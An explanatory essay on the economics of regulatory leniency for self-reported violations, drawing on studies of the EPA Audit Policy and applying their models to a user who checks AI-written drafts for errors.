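Suppose a firm's product would earn $10 million, and proof of its harm would lead to a $3 million fine. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, the firm earns $7 million with proof and up to $10 million without it, so it is better off not investigating. If the regulator bans such products, the firm earns $7 million with proof and nothing without it, so it has a reason to investigate. Raising the fine to $10 million removes that reason, because the firm then earns nothing either way.

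In the paper's analysis, the firm doesn't investigate at all if the fines, bans and investigations are set so that the regulator always makes the best decision after launch. When the expected harm is larger than the product's benefit to consumers, the law can still get the firm to investigate by limiting fines and the regulator's own investigations and by allowing bans without proof. No combination of these tools works when the expected harm is smaller than the benefit. Even when the tools work, they lead the regulator to make worse decisions, and in the paper's numerical examples the tradeoff is worthwhile only when the expected harm is fairly large.

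A cure period would make ignorance more attractive in this model. A firm that learned of the harm from the regulator could fix the product and avoid the fine, which raises U without raising K. The comparison is imperfect, because Figueroa and colleagues mainly have in mind products that are hard to modify after launch, and developers can often modify AI systems. They also assume that a firm can't hide what it finds. A firm that could keep bad results secret might be more willing to look for harm, but the public would benefit less.

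Competition can weaken the incentive further. In one of the paper's examples, a firm without rivals would spend 47.5% of its resources on investigating harm. When two firms compete and the better-funded product nearly always wins, neither spends anything. When luck matters more, each spends about 31%, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm rises to 52%. Competition between AI companies could resemble either case, so the model doesn't show how much they would check without a legal duty.

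## Lower penalties for those who report their own errors

A self-reporting discount is a lower penalty for a firm that discloses its own violation before anyone catches it, whereas a firm that fixes a violation within a cure period usually acts after a regulator has found it. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) describes American agencies that offer such discounts for fraud, Medicare violations and pollution. Economists have shown that a lower penalty for self-reporting need not make people less careful, because people who keep quiet often escape the full penalty anyway.

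### A certain payment instead of a gamble

Suppose the fine for a violation is $10,000 and inspectors catch half of all violators. A violator who stays silent then pays $5,000 on average. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, ask what happens if violators can instead confess and pay $5,000 for certain. They have no reason to stay silent, but breaking the law is no cheaper than before, so anyone who obeyed it to avoid an average loss of $5,000 will still obey it. In general, deterrence stays the same if

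r = p × s,

where r is the penalty for someone who confesses, p is the chance of catching someone who doesn't, and s is the penalty for those who get caught.

The regulator saves work because it doesn't have to inspect firms that confess. If 200 of 1,000 firms have broken the law, a regulator that inspects half of them all makes 500 inspections. If the 200 violators confess, it needs to inspect only half of the other 800, which takes 400 inspections, and a violator that stayed silent would still face a 50% chance of inspection. Violators who dislike risk also gain, because they can pay a certain $5,000 instead of facing a 50% chance of paying $10,000.

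The right discount for confessing depends on the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 50%, a confession should halve the penalty, and if it is 10%, a confession should cut the penalty by 90%. In a working version of the paper, Kaplow and Shavell (1991) conclude that the reduction should be large for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence and small for someone who waits until the police have a strong case. By this standard, some judges have been generous to lawyers who admitted to invented citations only after the judge had found them. Kaplow and Shavell thought, however, that most real discounts were too small to get people to come forward.

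Handling confessions also takes work. When a violator confesses, the regulator avoids an inspection it would have made with probability p, but it has to process a payment it would otherwise have collected only with probability p. At a 50% chance of detection, self-reporting saves money overall if an inspection costs more than processing a payment. At 10%, an inspection has to cost more than nine times as much. In some settings, confessions don't save any inspections. A police officer watching a road for illegal turns has to be there whether or not some drivers confess.

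### Repairs that would not otherwise happen

Kaplow and Shavell's argument concerns only penalties and the cost of enforcing them. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, also considers repair of the damage. If a chemical spill is worth the cost of cleaning up, a firm that reports it always cleans it up, while a firm that doesn't report it does so only if caught. Leniency for firms that report can therefore benefit the public even if it doesn't save the regulator money.

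Innes also finds that a regulator can threaten silent firms with a larger penalty at no cost, because firms that report never have to pay it. The regulator can then spend less on detection. If it catches a quarter of silent violators instead of half, it can keep silence equally unattractive by roughly doubling the penalty. This stops working when the penalty exceeds what the violator owns.

Leniency may also discourage cover-ups. According to *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008), a paper by Innes shows that violators who can report cheaply spend less on avoiding detection.

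### How far the penalty can fall

Case (c) of the worked example shows how large a discount can be before it discourages checking. The user can spend $30 checking an AI-written draft, other people find half of the errors that get out, and the sanction for an error they find is $1,300. A user who knows about a released error and says nothing pays, on average,

0.5 × ($100 + $1,300) = $700.

A user who reports the error pays $100 to fix it plus a reduced penalty, R. Reporting costs no more than staying silent if R is at most $600. That limit is slightly less than half of $1,300 because a user who reports always pays for the repair, while one who stays silent pays for it only half the time.

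The $30 check is worth making if a released error costs the user at least $333, so the penalty R must also be at least about $233. Any penalty between $233 and $600 gets this user both to check drafts before release and to report the errors the check missed.

| Reduced penalty (R) | Cost of a reported error to the user | Does the user report a known error? | What a check saves the user | Does the user check first? |
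|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | Yes | $9 | No |
| $200 | $300 | Yes | $27 | No |
| $300 | $400 | Yes | $36 | Yes |
| $600 | $700 | Yes, but only just | $63 | Yes |
| $800 | $900 | No, because silence costs $700 | $63 | Yes |

With no penalty for self-reported errors (top row), the user reports every error but doesn't check any output. At $300, the user in the example still checks, but someone whose check costs $50 would stop checking. Only a $600 penalty keeps every user's incentive to check as strong as it was without the discount.

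A weaker incentive to check isn't always bad, because early correction also reduces the harm. If the user reports and fixes the error before it has hurt anyone, it costs society only the $100 repair, as in case (b). A free pardon is then right, and it is efficient to skip the check and rely on correction. If other people have already lost $250 by the time the user acts, the error costs $350 and a check saves $31.50, which makes it just worthwhile. The right penalty is then $250. In general, R should equal the harm that the correction came too late to prevent.

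Innes reached a similar conclusion in a second paper from 1999. As *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) explains, when damage grows over time, it may be best to make reporting cheaper than silence so that more violators repair the damage early, although firms then take less care to prevent it.

The range from $233 to $600 also assumes that the user can't fix the error secretly. If a quiet repair leaves no evidence of the error, the user pays $100 and no penalty, which has the same effect on checking as a free pardon. Stafford's 2008 paper assumes that inspectors can't detect a violation once the firm has repaired it, so firms report only if they gain something else from it. The paper contrasts this with a 1996 model by Anthony Heyes, in which a firm can't clean up without the regulator noticing. A user could quietly replace a report on a website but would have to tell clients who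 had already downloaded it.

People also differ in how likely they are to get caught, so a discount can supplement enforcement but can't replace it. With R at $400, reporting costs $500 including the $100 repair, which is worthwhile only for users who face at least a 36% chance of detection. The regulator will therefore hear mostly from people it would probably have caught. At a 5% chance, silence costs an average of $70, which is less than the repair alone, so the user will stay silent even if the regulator waives the penalty.

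### Errors that the violator hasn't noticed

The argument so far assumes that the user knows about every released error without having to look for it. Kaplow and Shavell accept that some people don't know they have done anything wrong. A regulator could raise the penalty for not reporting until these people investigated their own conduct. But they would all have to pay for an investigation, whereas the regulator inspects only some of them, so the investigations could cost more than they save.

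In the example, leniency weakens the incentive to check less when the user is unaware of some errors, because a discount applies only to errors the user discovers. The rest still cost the user $700 each on average. Suppose the user learns of half the released errors before anyone else does. Even with a free pardon, the average cost of a released error is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $700 = $400, so the $30 check is still worthwhile. With a free pardon, the user would stop checking only if they learned of more than about 61% of released errors first.

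Errors are also harder to get corrected when the user doesn't know about them. Suppose the user has already released a draft without checking it and could look for errors now, again at a cost of $30 and with a 90% chance of finding one if it exists. The search is worthwhile only if reporting an error saves at least $333 over leaving it undiscovered. Leaving it costs $700 on average and reporting it costs $100 + R, so the penalty R can be at most about $267. If the penalty were $500, users who already knew of an error would still report it, but nobody would search for one.

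Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, study this problem in firms that could audit themselves for violations of environmental law. Firms may avoid audits because they fear that regulators will use the results against them. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that fines based on how hard a firm investigated can give it the right incentives both to look for violations and to fix them. Regulators can't see this effort directly, so they have to rely on signs of it, such as records of regular audits.

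### The EPA's conditions

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered leniency to firms that report themselves since 1995, under what it calls the Audit Policy. Its civil penalties generally have two parts, one for the severity of the violation and one to recover what the firm gained by breaking the law. According to EPA, a firm can avoid the whole of the first part if it meets nine conditions. Among other things:

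- it must find the violation through an environmental audit or a system for managing compliance
- it must disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it, and before a regulator would probably have found it
- it must fix the violation and repair any damage, in most cases within 60 days
- it must take steps to prevent the violation from happening again
- it can't have had the same or a closely related violation at that facility in the past three years
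- the violation can't have caused serious actual harm or broken a court order or earlier agreement.

Several of these conditions fit the theory well. Requiring disclosure before a regulator would have found the violation limits the discount to cases where a firm might have escaped detection by staying silent. The rule on repeat violations makes it hard for a firm to plan on a pardon every year. A pardon would be too generous for serious harm, because later repair can't fully undo it.

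A firm that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets a 75% reduction. For the user in the example, that would leave a penalty of $325, which is within the range that preserves the incentives both to check and to report. The extra 25% for systematic discovery rewards firms for looking for violations, much as Pfaff and Sanchirico recommend. Texas's defence for firms that discover their own AI violations doesn't depend on whether the discovery was systematic.

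The 21 days begin when any employee or agent of the facility has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that there may be a violation. A manager therefore can't delay the deadline by ignoring what a technician has noticed. But if a firm has never checked for violations, the 21 days may not have begun.

The EPA can recover what a firm gained from a violation even if it forgives the rest of the penalty. Stafford gives the example of a facility that fails to test its waste for several months and then reports itself. It must pay what it saved by not testing, so it gains nothing by breaking the rule on purpose.

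This works because the violation is the missing test. It would work less well for an error that got through because a check was skipped. In the example, a user who skips ten $30 checks saves $300 and releases one error on average. If the regulator waives the sanction and takes back only the $30 saved on the faulty draft, the user pays $130, including the $100 repair, and is still $170 ahead.

Stafford found penalty data for 70% of the disclosures made to the EPA from 2001 to 2005, and the EPA waived all penalties in 97% of those cases. The EPA has since automated some of the process. When firms disclose certain violations of a law on hazardous chemicals and certify that they meet all nine conditions, an online system closes the case without a civil penalty, according to National Law Review. The EPA said it would spot-check these disclosures.

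Such leniency may be close to what Kaplow and Shavell's formula implies. In 2005, the EPA inspected or evaluated about 21,000 of the 1.1 million facilities it regulated, or 1.9%. If that were a violator's chance of getting caught, a 98% discount for self-reporting would leave deterrence unchanged, because the expected penalty was already only about 2% of the full one. The real chance was probably higher for many violators, because the EPA concentrates on facilities with bad records and states carry out inspections too.

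### What firms disclosed

About 1,500 facilities disclosed a violation in 2005. Most disclosures in the policy's early years were minor. In a 2004 study that Stafford summarises, Pfaff and Sanchirico found that more than 90% of the violations disclosed in cases filed from 1994 to 1999 concerned reporting or record-keeping. They suggested that firms might be disclosing minor violations as "red herrings" to discourage inspections or distract regulators from worse problems.

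Other explanations are more innocent. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm, so the successful disclosures can't include the worst ones. The EPA can also still recover whatever a firm saved by breaking the rules, so firms gain most from disclosing violations that saved them little, such as forgetting to send in a form. Some paperwork violations do matter, because firefighters need to know which chemicals a factory stores. Still, the figures suggest that firms mostly disclosed violations that were easy to fix, so the figures provide little evidence about whether leniency would lead firms to disclose serious ones.

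The evidence is mixed on whether inspections encourage firms to report their own violations. In theory, frequent inspections should produce more reports, because silence is riskier. Stafford's 2007 study of hazardous-waste facilities found this pattern. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence of it when comparing 551 companies that disclosed violations between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught. But the companies that were caught had probably been inspected more than average, which would make it hard to see whether inspections encourage disclosure. The same study found that large companies were more likely to use the policy than small ones.

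Stafford also found that facilities were less likely to be inspected after they disclosed a violation. A firm hiding a problem with its storage tanks could report a missing form to keep inspectors away.

### Whether leniency replaced care

Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, explains how a penalty discount can make some firms less careful and others more willing to repair the damage. Suppose a facility that doesn't invest in compliance has a 50% chance of a violation. Inspectors find 40% of violations, and each one they find costs the facility $400,000 in fines and repairs. Not complying costs 0.5 × 0.4 × $400,000 = $80,000 on average, so a facility will comply if it can do so for $50,000 but not if it would have to spend $100,000.

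Now suppose a facility can audit itself for $10,000 and report and repair any violation it finds for $40,000. With a 50% chance of a violation, auditing without complying costs an average of $10,000 + 0.5 × $40,000 = $30,000, so both facilities will choose it. The first facility will now repair violations instead of preventing them, while the second, which used to do neither, will start repairing them. Whether the public gains depends on how many facilities of each kind there are and whether repair is as good as prevention.

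If the regulator no longer needs to inspect as many of the facilities that report themselves, it can improve this result by inspecting more of the others and catching more deliberate violators.

Stafford's 2008 model adds a way for disclosure to weaken compliance with rules that the lower penalties don't cover. In the model, facilities can break the law deliberately, by not controlling their pollution, or accidentally, through a spill, but they can get lower penalties only for spills. The regulator inspects facilities with bad records more often, and a facility can leave this group by passing an inspection or by disclosing a spill.

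In one illustration, passing an inspection gives a facility a 20% chance of leaving the group, while disclosing a spill gives it an 80% chance. Some facilities therefore disclose their spills and stop controlling their pollution. Others with good records take less care to keep them, because a good record is now easier to regain. But disclosure doesn't help a facility if an inspector catches it polluting in the same period, so some facilities start both auditing and controlling pollution when they would otherwise have done neither. Each of these changes happens only within a fairly narrow range of costs, and Stafford had no data on how many real facilities fall within those ranges.

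A rise in disclosures is therefore a poor measure of success. The EPA presented a 26% increase in companies disclosing violations as a highlight of its work in 2002. In Stafford's model, disclosures can rise while pollution control gets worse. They can also fall when pollution control improves, for example if a higher fine for undisclosed spills leads more facilities to find and repair them without telling anyone.

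Stafford (2005) studied about 9,500 facilities that handled large amounts of hazardous waste between 1992 and 2001, and found no significant evidence that the federal policy had changed overall compliance. State laws on audits and self-reporting may have reduced violations. The result doesn't support critics who feared that the federal policy would make firms careless, or supporters who expected it to improve compliance. But it is weak evidence against either view, because so few facilities used the policy that even a large effect on them might not show up in the total. The study also counted only violations that inspectors found.

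Toffel and Short compared 688 facilities that had used it to disclose violations with more than 19,000 that had not, all subject to the Clean Air Act. They matched the two groups by industry and by their inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. They counted releases of toxic chemicals from events outside normal operations, such as burst tanks, at the facilities that had to report them.

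| Change after disclosure, compared with similar facilities that didn't disclose | All facilities | Clean recent record | Recent violations or enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal toxic releases | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | No significant change |
| Inspections | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No significant change |

The decline in inspections seems justified, since it occurred at the facilities that had become safer. In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) reach the same conclusion and add that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance. In hazardous-waste enforcement, however, Stafford found that facilities with good records got a smaller reduction in inspections than those with poor ones. The two studies covered different laws and used different methods, so regulators may have responded differently.

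Toffel and Short's results count against the idea that leniency makes everyone careless, but they don't prove that it makes firms careful. Hiring a good environmental manager may lead a firm both to start reporting its violations and to have fewer accidents, and matching firms by their past records can't rule this out. The study also measured what firms did after they had disclosed a violation and promised to keep auditing themselves, not whether the prospect of a pardon had made them, or firms that never reported anything, less careful beforehand.

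Firms that promise to keep auditing themselves may also need supervision. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes later research by Short on hundreds of industrial facilities. The research found that firms that committed to policing themselves complied better, but only under certain conditions, and that regulators got better results by watching these firms than by warning them.
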